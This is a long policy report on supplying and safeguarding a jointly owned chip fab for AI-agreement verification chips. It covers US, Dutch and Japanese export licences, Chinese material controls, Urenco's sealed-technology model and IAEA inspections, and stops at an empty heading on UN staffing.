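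## Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China under US equipment permits

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, have three large plants in China. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND flash, which keeps its data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi, and its plant in Dalian, which it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020, makes NAND. Both companies have their own process recipes, experienced engineers and plenty of money. But they need American machines and parts, and the US government has changed the terms for getting them several times since 2022.

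### From standing permission to a yearly licence

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, restricted sales of US machines to Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. The limits for memory were 128 layers for NAND and 18 nm for DRAM, which covered the newer products made at Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. BIS gave both companies a one-year exemption, then replaced it in October 2023 by expanding their existing status as validated end-users.

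A validated end-user is a named foreign site that can receive listed US items without a separate licence for each shipment. A committee of officials from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments vets each site and decides which machines, software and technical knowledge it may receive, according to BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). In return, the company must keep records and accept reviews by US officials. Nam (2026) writes in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the 2023 change effectively let SK Hynix bring in American equipment indefinitely.

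The indefinite authorisation lasted a little over two years. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would remove all three plants from the programme on 31 December. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose its status on the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

BIS's announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), objects that no US-owned fab in China had the same privilege. It doesn't accuse the companies of any misuse. US law also let BIS make the change without consulting anyone first. The organization could therefore lose a permission of this kind even if it kept every promise it made.

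BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year, or more than six a week for each plant. It estimated the added work at 495 hours, based on half an hour to fill in each form. The estimate leaves out the time companies spend waiting and negotiating, which is probably greater.

Samsung and SK Hynix got annual licences for 2026 instead, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. The licences cover limited quantities of certain equipment, and the companies can't use them to upgrade their technology or expand capacity, according to Nam. In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence. It is unclear whether Samsung had got any further.

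SK Hynix also wants to equip a cleanroom at Dalian that it built in 2023 and left empty. It argues that this wouldn't be an expansion because the room already exists. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, has said he doesn't want more American machines going to China to add capacity, but the Commerce Department hasn't formally refused. Executives from Solidigm, SK Hynix's US subsidiary, met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company also needs the Treasury to waive its limits on investment in China, and the Treasury is waiting for Commerce to decide, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026).

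Solidigm is considering a $45 billion investment in New York, and SK Hynix says that higher production at Dalian would help pay for it. The Dalian permit has become part of a negotiation over two other factories. The organization would have no factories to offer the United States, so for a permit it would have to rely on the US government's interest in the AI agreement.

The argument over the empty cleanroom could easily recur at the organization's fab. If the fab opened with one etching machine and the organization later wanted a second as a backup, a licence that forbade expansion might block the purchase, even if the organization did not intend to make more chips. The organization should therefore ask for a licence that explicitly permits changes such as adding backup machines, replacing a discontinued model with a newer one, and changing a step when a chemical disappears from the market.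 *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies plan to spend more on upgrading their Chinese production lines through 2027. It is unclear how much of this their licences will allow.

### What decides whether a machine needs a licence

An exporter has to check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it, because any one of these can be enough to require a licence.

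The US control list describes items by technical measurements, such as how finely a lithography machine can print. Most older chipmaking machines fall into a broad category that exporters can send to most countries without a licence. For a more capable machine, an exporter may need a licence to ship to China but not to Germany. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that can't receive US items without a licence, which it often refuses. Even an ordinary machine can need a licence if the exporter knows that a Chinese fab will use it to make advanced chips.

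BIS can also write to an exporter and require a licence for sales that didn't previously need one. In May 2025 it did this to companies that sell chip-design software in China, and it withdrew the requirement about six weeks later. So a lawyer can't assure the organization that a purchase that needs no licence today will still need none next year.

These rules also apply to many machines made outside the United States. A foreign machine needs US permission, just as an American one would, if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%. For some advanced machines, any American part is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. US citizens and residents also need a licence to help with advanced chipmaking in China,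 whoever made the machines.

BIS has exempted the Netherlands and Japan from much of this because they have their own controls, but it could end the exemption. ASML's lithography machines would be hard to keep outside US jurisdiction, since many use lasers from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary.

### A 130 nm and a 28 nm fab in a third country

The verification chip's node makes a large difference to which machines need a licence. The US rules estimate the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print as

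R = 0.25 × λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of its light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light its lens can collect. The threshold is 45 nm. A 130 nm process mostly uses light of 248 nm, and a lens with an NA of 0.8 gives a result of about 78 nm, well outside the controls. A machine with 193 nm light and an NA of 0.93 gives 52 nm, still outside.

A 28 nm process normally needs immersion lithography for its finest layers. An immersion machine holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35 and lowers the resolution limit to 36 nm. The US controls also consider overlay, the error in placing one layer on top of another, and cover immersion machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm. Some older immersion machines have a larger error and might still be accurate enough for 28 nm, but the organization would probably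 have to buy them used, as Angstrem-T did with its machines.

The Netherlands requires a licence to send ASML's NXT:1970i and later immersion models anywhere outside the EU. Since April 2025 it has also controlled some measuring and inspection machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. These controls cover all destinations, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions. The United States applies many of its newest controls only to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. For a fab in a country such as Malaysia, the Dutch and Japanese licences could therefore be harder to avoid than the American one.

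| | 130 nm fab | 28 nm fab |
|---|---|---|
| Main lithography machines | 248 nm light, outside the controls | Immersion, mostly inside the controls |
| US licence | Usually none, unless the owner or use requires one | For some machines, depending on the country, owner and use |
| Dutch licence | Usually none | For most immersion machines and some inspection machines |
| Japanese licence | Usually none | For listed machines, with a simpler procedure for some countries |
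| No clear answer | Whether China's share would count as ownership | The same, and which deposition and etching machines are advanced enough for the lists |

The last row is uncertain partly because the lists classify machines by what they can do, not by the node they are used for. A new deposition machine may be capable of 7 nm work even if the fab wants it only for 28 nm. The organization could ask the manufacturer for a less capable version, but few manufacturers would redesign a machine for a customer that wanted only one or two.

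### China as part-owner

None of the three countries bans sales to a fab just because the Chinese government is a member of the body that owns it. But their rules are written for companies with shareholders, so they are hard to apply to a fab owned by such a body.

In September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and a similar list of military end-users to any foreign business they own at least half of. A significant minority stake is a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to investigate further, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). BIS combines the stakes of different listed owners and looks at ownership rather than control, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. If Entity List companies held China's 30% share of the fab and another party's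 20% share, the whole fab would fall under the restrictions, even if the remaining parties held most of the votes.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027, when the current US–China trade truce ends. BIS can restore the rule without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

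China could avoid the problem by joining through a ministry instead of a listed company. The organization could also have no shares. Most international organizations have members who pay contributions and vote, and nobody owns a percentage of the World Health Organization, for example. The Affiliates Rule probably wouldn't apply to a body like that, but this isn't stated in the rule, and a cautious exporter might still see China's membership as a red flag. The organization should get a written ruling from each supplier's government before it orders anything.

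Some of the verification chips might go into military data centres, if the agreement covered these. US rules restrict exports that support military uses in China, and it isn't clear whether a chip that checks a military computer's compliance counts as support. The organization might also need permission to ship chips for non-military use, though this seems less of a problem. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences when foreign foundries make advanced chips for Chinese companies, and Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. That rule applies only to chips above a certain performance level, which a verification chip made at 130 nm or 28 nm is very unlikely to reach.

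### Parts, software and technicians

A licence to buy a machine doesn't necessarily cover its maintenance by the manufacturer. The control list classifies each spare part separately, so a part can be controlled even if the machine it fits is not. A software update sent over the internet still counts as an export. Repair advice can also need a licence, whether a technician gives it in person or by video, and the same rule affects whom the fab can employ.

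Manufacturers like to diagnose faults remotely by connecting to a machine, reading its logs and telling the fab what to adjust. The organization couldn't allow a live connection, because anyone with access to it might read the recipe or change the settings. Its staff could instead copy the logs to a disk, let the parties' inspectors check the copy and remove the recipe data, and send the rest to the manufacturer. A one-hour repair might then take several days, but the fab could tolerate the delay because it would stand idle for much of the year. It could also keep its own service laptops on site so that visiting technicians didn't have to bring theirs.

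US manufacturers can't service machines in China's most advanced fabs, but Dutch and Japanese manufacturers can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to maintain and calibrate the machines and replace parts. Members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close this gap.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* sets out the terms of the MATCH Act. The bill would ban exports of immersion lithography machines to anywhere in China. Suppliers would also need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to sell machines or spare parts to the fabs of five named Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) or to service the machines already there. If the Netherlands and Japan didn't adopt matching controls within 150 days, the United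 States would extend its own rules to their companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the bill, but it had not become law by October, when IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk.

The MATCH Act would affect a third-country fab mainly through its owners, because it covers affiliates of the five companies as well as their own plants. SMIC and Hua Hong, the two largest Chinese foundries, would be natural choices to represent China in a shared fab, but the fab could lose its service contracts if they were involved.

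Some experts think China's advanced machines would all stop within a year without service, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk itself argues that maintenance would be easier to replace than this suggests, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China. Those engineers would still be there after the companies left, perhaps at a higher salary. ChinaTalk expects more trouble with parts. An ASML machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and nobody seems sure whether either could still deliver one. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute.

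The organization could learn from this by employing its own service engineers from the start. It would have to pay the manufacturers to train them and to provide service manuals and diagnostic software. Manufacturers are reluctant to do this because servicing can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income, according to ChinaTalk. But a fab with a hundred machines is a small customer, and a manufacturer might prefer a single training fee to years of difficult visits under guard.

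### What China could withhold

China could also interrupt supplies. In December 2024 it stopped exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond, and tightened its checks on graphite. It suspended these measures for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exporting dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The fab could therefore have trouble with Chinese law if it used restricted Chinese materials in chips for American military data centres, just as it might with US law if it made chips for Chinese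 military data centres.

A plain silicon process needs little or no gallium, but it uses tungsten to connect the transistors to the metal lines above them. China has required licences for exports of several tungsten products since February 2025. A tungsten film 300 nm thick on a 200 mm wafer weighs about 0.18 g. If the process deposits six such films, the 5,400 wafers in the illustrative order of five million chips need about 6 kg. Even if the machines wasted nine-tenths of the tungsten, 60 kg would be enough, and the organization could buy that in advance. It would be harder to protect the machine makers, who need Chinese rare earths for the magnets in the machines' motors. China has suspended its newest restrictions on rare earths as part of the truce that also postponed the Affiliates Rule.

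China can supply machines as well as withhold materials. Its etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk. Its lithography is much weaker. The Shanghai company SMEE sells a 90 nm machine, which should be enough for a 130 nm process, but Tom's Hardware says nobody has confirmed that SMEE's immersion machine is in production use. An all-Chinese fab therefore looks possible at 130 nm but not yet at 28 nm. Either fab would require the other parties to trust machines and software from a single rival.

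### The San Francisco Declaration

A few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. The other signatories are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA. They agreed to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to stop people stealing or smuggling sensitive technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

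The declaration's definition of sensitive technology includes the materials, knowledge and components that go into it, so spare parts and repair advice could both be covered. The declaration is meant to prevent the "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" of such technology, according to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. A licensed sale to an international organization isn't theft or illicit transfer, but a signatory that regarded China as hostile could say that a purchase by a partly Chinese-owned fab was an acquisition by a hostile actor.

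Press reports describe a shared framework and don't mention any new licensing rules, so the declaration probably doesn't change any exporter's legal position yet. It matters more for the choice of host. Singapore already has several foreign-owned fabs and would otherwise be an attractive site, but it has now promised to help protect the technology that China's engineers would work with. The organization would want the signatories to state that the fab is an agreed exception.

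The Netherlands hasn't signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says that the Netherlands and Taiwan have both chosen to work with the group without signing. That gives the Dutch government a little more freedom to approve a sale by ASML, unless the United States invokes its own rules on foreign-made machines.

### What legal immunity would change

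An international organization usually has legal immunity from its members' courts, and their police can't enter its premises without permission. These protections help little with export controls, as a dispute in 2012 showed. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, had sent computer equipment, some of it American, to the patent offices of North Korea and Iran under a programme that supplied many countries. A US bank held up a payment for the North Korean shipment because of US sanctions, and members of Congress accused WIPO of helping two hostile governments.

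WIPO's lawyers argued that national export laws didn't bind an international organization. The outside reviewers it hired broadly accepted this, but couldn't understand why WIPO had thought its members would approve. The UN committee overseeing sanctions on North Korea found no breach. WIPO still stopped supplying computers through the programme and agreed to check with the UN about future work in countries under sanctions.

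WIPO won the legal argument but still changed its behaviour, because it depended on others who had no immunity. The US bank had to obey US law, and members of Congress could threaten WIPO's funding. The organization's fab would depend on others far more than WIPO did. WIPO could buy an office computer in any shop, but the organization would need the same few manufacturers for decades, and those manufacturers could be fined by their governments for an illegal shipment.

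The treaties that give UN bodies their immunity also exempt articles that a body imports or exports for its official use from "prohibitions and restrictions". The organization could ask for the same clause. But when ASML ships a machine to the fab, ASML is the exporter, and the Dutch government probably would not accept the clause in place of ASML's licence. The United States has joined the treaty that covers the UN but not the one that covers specialised agencies such as WIPO.

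Immunity could even make a licence harder to get. Governments are more willing to approve a sale if they can later check that the machine is still where it should be. If the fab's premises were closed to national officials, the suppliers' governments would have to rely on the organization's word. The organization should therefore agree to such checks in advance. The parties will want observers in the building anyway, and some of those observers could count machines as well as wafers.

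### Preparing for a lost permit

The organization could ask for a standing licence in the agreement. US export rules already let companies send many kinds of equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency for its nuclear inspections without an individual licence, and they make a similar exception for the body that inspects chemical weapons sites. These exceptions are a modest precedent, because they cover inspectors' instruments, which are much less sensitive than a whole factory.

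BIS could remove an exception for the fab from its regulations as quickly as it ended the one for the Korean plants. A promise in a treaty or an act of Congress would be more secure. It may also be necessary, because if Congress passed the MATCH Act, no president acting alone could grant an exemption from its bans. The licence should cover parts, software, advice and technicians as well as machines, and every government whose companies supply the fab would have to agree to it. It should require long notice before any of these governments could withdraw. Samsung and SK Hynix had about four months, but two years, with deliveries continuing, would give the organization time to find other suppliers.

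No treaty can prevent a government from breaking its word, so the organization would also need its own supplies. A small fab is especially fragile because it may have only one machine of each type. Suppose it has 60 types, and each machine has a 1% chance every month of a fault that only its manufacturer can fix. The chance that all 60 keep working through a six-month cut-off is 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 3%. With two machines of every type, the chance that at least one of each still works is about 81%. Real faults are less independent than this calculation assumes, and good repair staff would improve both figures, but a second set of machines would clearly help a great deal. Commercial fabs already have this protection because they need several machines of most types.

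Buying from both blocs could help, depending on how the organization did it. If it bought lithography machines from the Netherlands and etching machines from China, either side could stop the fab. Suppose each bloc independently has a 20% chance of cutting off supplies in the next ten years. The chance that at least one does so is 36%, compared with 20% if the organization relied on one bloc. If it instead bought a Western and a Chinese machine for every step, only a cut-off by both would stop the fab, and the chance of that is 4%. In a serious crisis, though, the two decisions probably wouldn't be independent.

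Duplication would take a lot of engineers' time, because each step would need two sets of settings and the reliability tests would have to cover chips made with each. It isn't yet possible at 28 nm, because no Chinese immersion machine has been proven. Some Chinese machines also contain foreign parts, and the United States has put SMEE and Naura, one of China's largest equipment makers, on the Entity List. A Chinese supplier might therefore run short of parts when the organization most needed that supplier.

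The cheapest protection is probably a stock of finished chips. Samsung can't store several years' output of memory, because customers would no longer want it, but a verification chip doesn't have to improve every year. If a tenth of the five million chips needed replacing each year, a five-year reserve would be 2.5 million chips, or about 2,700 wafers at the yield assumed earlier. The fab could make them straight after the first order, while its permits were still valid. If a supplier's government then withdrew its permission, the parties would have five years to restore the agreement or get the machines working again. They would need to divide the reserve between several guarded sites, so that no party could seize all of it when it left the agreement.

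## Urenco, a jointly owned company with sealed technology

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, and British, Dutch and German owners have held equal shares in it since the 1970s. Its machines could also make material for nuclear weapons, so the three governments keep the design secret, but they still have to let international inspectors check what the plants are doing. The organization would be in a similar position, because the licensor would want its recipe kept secret and the parties would want to be sure what the fab was making.

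Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations need between 3% and 6%, according to Pintat's (2005) French Senate report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*. Weapons usually need about 90%. A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves a little more uranium-235 near the middle. One pass enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many centrifuges in a cascade, where each stage feeds its gas to the next.

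### Three owners and one committee

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published it as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each government, or a company it chooses, has the right to an equal share in the business. According to Pintat, in 2005 the Dutch state held one third, British Nuclear Fuels held another, and the German power companies RWE and E.ON held the last third between them.

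A Joint Committee with one member from each government supervises the company and takes every decision unanimously. It must approve the sites of major plants, changes in ownership, and any export of the technology outside the three countries. Urenco must obey the committee's orders but otherwise runs its own business.

Three allies could accept these vetoes, but if the United States and China each had a veto over the fab's machines, either could stop production by refusing to approve a replacement. The organization would do better to require unanimity for only a few decisions, such as disclosing the recipe or moving the fab, and to let its managers carry out repairs.

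The treaty also sends unresolved disputes to arbitration, unless a government objects on security grounds. The organization couldn't copy that exception, because almost any serious dispute about a verification chip would be about security.

The choice of site was sensitive from the start. The German pilot plant was located in the Netherlands "for political reasons", according to WISE, an anti-nuclear group. Unease about an enrichment plant in Germany less than 25 years after the war was probably one reason. A party to the chip agreement might similarly accept a fab in another country in return for an equal share in it.

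The three countries follow a common classification policy and accept each other's security clearances. A visitor to a restricted area needs a clearance from his own government, which tells the host country in advance what he may see. The arrangement works because all three want to keep the same secrets from the same outsiders. A clearance certifies that someone is loyal to his own government, but at the organization's fab the other parties might fear an engineer because of that loyalty.

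A government can leave with one year's notice, but its duties on secrecy, peaceful use and inspections continue until the governments agree on replacements. The Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank lists no withdrawals. The organization would need a similar clause, because a departing party's engineers would still know the recipe and where the inspectors look.

### Half the shares and none of the designs

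By the early 2000s, France needed to replace its enrichment plant at Tricastin, which used a different process and consumed the electricity from three nuclear reactors. Centrifuges needed about a fiftieth of the energy, so Areva, the French nuclear company, bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the Urenco subsidiary that develops and makes them.

France joined the other three governments in the Treaty of Cardiff, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). The treaty requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC does not by itself give a shareholder access to classified information. Areva could therefore own half the company without being entitled to see its designs. People from outside the four countries can see the more sensitive classified information only if a committee of the four governments unanimously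 agrees.

ETC remained the sole owner of the technology, according to Pintat, and Areva received a licence to use it. Areva expected its new plant to cost about €3 billion, more than half of it for centrifuges from ETC. The operator learns what it needs to build and run the plant, but not the classified details of how to make a centrifuge. A trade-press article reposted by Sortir du nucléaire, a French anti-nuclear network, calls this a "black box" plant and reports that Urenco didn't expect to lose its technical lead over Areva.

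Urenco has supplied its own plant at Eunice, New Mexico, in the same way. According to *Limiting transfers of enrichment reprocessing technology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, no sensitive technology passes to the United States. Russia has also supplied two Chinese plants on black-box terms. That precedent is more useful for the organization because Russia and China, unlike the Urenco countries, have no shared system of clearances.

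The buyers in these cases could already enrich uranium, so if one had broken the seal, the supplier would have lost business but no other country would have gained its first enrichment plant. Suppliers also vet buyers. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, agreed not to send enrichment technology to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or in breach of it, according to the text reproduced by EDAM (2012). A chip licensor would have the same reassurance about a broken seal at 130 nm or 28 nm, since China already makes chips at both nodes.

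US law treats some nuclear data as secret even when a foreign company's machines produced it. A 2011 agreement on further American plants with ETC centrifuges sets out a procedure for giving the Europeans access to such data (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology*, 2012). Without that procedure, ETC might have been unable to study the performance of its own machines. The fab's host could easily create the same problem by classifying test results or camera recordings, so it should promise in advance that the parties will always be able to see them.

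The technology isn't completely sealed, even in the United States. Some classified information enters the country under the 2011 agreement, and it normally goes first to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must protect it as strictly as the Europeans do. A fab's host would also want some facts about the process, if only because fabs use poisonous and explosive gases.

### Whether a fab can be a black box

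Centrifuges are unusually easy to seal because the operator seldom has a reason to look inside. Each one runs in a closed casing, often for more than a decade, and if one fails, the operator can isolate it and leave it in place.

Technicians regularly open a fab's etching and deposition machines to clean the chambers and replace worn parts. Process engineers adjust the settings as results drift. An operator who couldn't see the settings could load wafers and respond to alarms, but would struggle to find out why yield had fallen.

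The parties could set up a company like ETC to hold the recipe and employ the few engineers who knew it. The company would load the settings onto the machines in encrypted form and send its own staff to maintain the machines. But keeping ten such engineers on duty around the clock would require about fifty people, allowing for shifts, holidays and illness, and that is a lot of people to trust with a secret. The fab needs few wafers, so it could need fewer engineers if it processed wafers only during the day and left the machines idling at night.

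Areva's position also suggests a way to pay for the fab. Parties could own equal shares without any right to the recipe. A licensor would then find Chinese or American co-ownership less alarming, but would still worry about the inspectors.

### Two hours' notice

Governments with centrifuge programmes had the same worry about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, because its inspectors come from many countries. The Urenco governments, the United States, Japan and Australia worked out a common approach with the IAEA and Euratom, its European counterpart, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of 1980–1983. The options ranged from keeping inspectors out of the centrifuge halls to giving them regular access. Agreeing on the same rules also ensured that no participating country had to reveal more than its competitors.

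Most of the inspectors' work happens outside the halls, where they weigh the uranium cylinders and take samples. What goes into the plant should match what comes out:

F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

Here F, P and T are the weights of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. A plant that turns 100 tonnes of natural uranium into fuel with 4.5% uranium-235 and waste with 0.25% should produce about 10.6 tonnes of fuel and 89.4 tonnes of waste. If the cylinders hold less, some uranium may be missing.

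But an operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to weapons grade and take it away, and the records for the declared cylinders would still balance. The inspectors therefore need to see the centrifuge halls, and the project's compromise lets them enter within two hours of asking, typically four to twelve times a year. In two hours the operator can arrange an escort and cover sensitive equipment, but can't rebuild the pipework.

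The pipework matters because weapons-grade uranium takes many more stages than reactor fuel. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by α, the minimum number of stages is

N = ln(R_out/R_in) / ln α

where R is that ratio at the start and the end. With an α of 1.3, going from 0.7% to 4.5% takes about 7 stages and going from 0.7% to 90% takes about 27. The operator would have to connect cascades that normally run separately, or send the gas through the same one several times.

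Inspectors walk an agreed route and look for extra pipes, changed valves, and places where someone could attach an undeclared cylinder. They can also hold a radiation detector against certain pipes to estimate how enriched the gas inside is. Since the 1990s they have wiped surfaces with cloths, because a laboratory can identify tiny particles of highly enriched uranium long after the plant made them. They see the outside of the centrifuge casings but don't learn what the rotor is made of, how its bearings work or how fast it spins.

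The visits have to be unpredictable because misuse could be quick. Making material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the measure analysts use for enrichment. Urenco's plants could do about 6 million units a year in 2005, according to Pintat, so together they could have done this in about seven hours. A more plausible cheat might divert one cascade with a capacity of 50,000 units a year, which would need about five weeks, or a tenth of a year. With twelve visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls in those five weeks is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. With four visits, it is 34%. The cloth samples improve the odds of detection because traces remain after the misuse has stopped.

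If the uranium in the cylinders balances and the visits find nothing wrong, inspectors can reasonably conclude that the plant made only the fuel it declared, but they can't rule out a secret plant somewhere else.

Random visits alone would work badly in a fab. A lithography machine can print one layer on a lot of 25 wafers in about fifteen minutes, so a saboteur could swap a mask and put the right one back long before an inspector arrived. The organization would need the permanent observers and cameras that Aarne and Petrie propose. Inspectors could still use short-notice visits to check the cameras, open machines or count the masks in storage.

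### The leak through a subcontractor

The most damaging leak from Urenco's programme came through a supplier. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate secret German documents about an advanced centrifuge. By most accounts, he wasn't cleared for work that sensitive.

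A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan and reported him. FDO moved Khan to other work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan at the end of that year with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan's programme to enrich uranium for weapons relied partly on technology stolen from Urenco, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

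Khan's first job at FDO was less sensitive than what he ended up reading. The organization should clear people for each task, and again when the task changes, whether they work for the fab or a supplier. Translation needs particular care because a fab with Chinese, American and other staff would constantly translate machine manuals, fault reports and inspection records, and its translators might see more of the process than most engineers.

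The names of the suppliers were valuable too, because Pakistan could approach the same companies for parts. A chip fab's supplier list would be less useful to a thief, since the industry's suppliers are well known, than to a saboteur, who could learn which small company repaired the circuit boards or delivered the photoresist. The organization could make sabotage harder by buying some supplies through intermediaries, so that the manufacturer didn't know which batch was going to the fab.

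A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons hadn't been properly served. Under the Treaty of Almelo, only the country where a leak happens can investigate and prosecute it. The other governments can offer evidence and must be told whether it prosecuted. Rivals would want more, because the host might protect its own spy. Each party should at least be able to have a suspect's access suspended during an investigation. Some parties would misuse this power, so the suspension should be short unless an independent panel extends it.

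Khan's case is less useful for working out how to prevent Trojans, because he copied information and took it away, whereas a saboteur has to change something and leave it changed. Searching bags and limiting access to documents might have stopped Khan, but a technician who already knows the settings can sabotage a machine without carrying anything. To catch such a technician, the fab would have to log every change and have a second person from a rival party approve it.

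### Sealed steps and hidden changes

Even when a centrifuge is sealed, a laboratory can check its product by measuring the share of uranium-235 in a few grams of the uranium. Measuring what a chip is made of would not reveal a Trojan, because a chip's behaviour depends on how its parts are arranged.

An enrichment plant and the organization's fab also differ in who might cheat. At an enrichment plant, inspectors worry mainly about the operator, and sealing the centrifuges makes it harder for the operator to build a secret plant with the same design. The company that made the centrifuges usually has no reason to help the operator cheat. At the fab, the company that supplied the recipe might be working for a party that wanted a Trojan in the chips, and a complete seal would hide that company's work from the people meant to check it.

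A partial seal is more promising. Most settings affect the whole wafer and can't add a hidden circuit, so the parties could let the licensor hide the settings of furnaces, cleaning baths and most etching and deposition machines. Lithography machines, masks and any machine with a beam that can draw on a chosen spot would have to stay open to inspection. The licensor would lose some secrets but could keep many of the exact temperatures, gas flows and times that make the process work.

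The difference affects how many chips the parties would have to test. The illustrative order needs about 5,400 wafers, each with about 934 working chips. A sealed furnace or etcher that altered a wafer would normally affect all of it, so testing one chip from each wafer would catch a change that the test could recognise. That would use up about 5,400 chips, or about 0.1% of the order. If a sealed lithography machine altered a single chip on one wafer, the same sampling would have only a 1 in 934 chance of picking that chip.

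Inspectors would also need to know that a sealed machine was what the licensor claimed. They could photograph a few wafers before and after each sealed step. A deposition machine should cover the existing pattern evenly, and an etcher should remove only what the resist leaves exposed. Unexpected shapes would be a reason to open the machine. The photographs would reveal something about the step, but much less than its settings would.

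Photographs and ordinary electrical tests might still miss some sabotage. For example, a sealed step might leave the metal lines slightly weak, so that chips worked when new but began to fail after three years. The saboteur couldn't control the exact date, but widespread failures could leave a rival's data centres without valid certificates. The parties' own laboratories should therefore run long ageing tests on chips from every lot, and the organization should hold back part of each lot until the results are in.

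The licensor and the parties would also have to agree on what happens when a test fails. The licensor could give a full record of the sealed settings to a small panel of engineers whom it and all the parties accept. The panel would open the record for a particular step only if inspectors found something they couldn't explain. It would tell the parties whether the step was sound, without showing them the settings. This requires a lot of trust in a few people, and a party that disliked the answer could accuse them of bias.

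The organization should settle these arrangements before it orders the machines, because cameras and points for sampling and photographing wafers affect the fab's layout.

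## How the United Nations and the IAEA employ nationals of rival states

The United Nations has employed citizens of rival states in the same offices since the 1940s. Article 100 of its Charter (*Chapter XV*) forbids staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints staff according to rules made by the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Secretary-General must put efficiency, competence and integrity first, while paying "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible.

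The organization could copy both articles almost word for word. It could also borrow from the standards of conduct of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2017), under which staff don't represent their governments in any sense, even if they are on loan from one. But a spy would also promise independence. In IPS's *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026), Samir Sanbar, a former senior UN official, recalled his own oath and said he wasn't sure whether staff still had to take it, now that several former government officials had joined. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both found ways to influence which of their citizens could work at the UN.

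### The American loyalty programme

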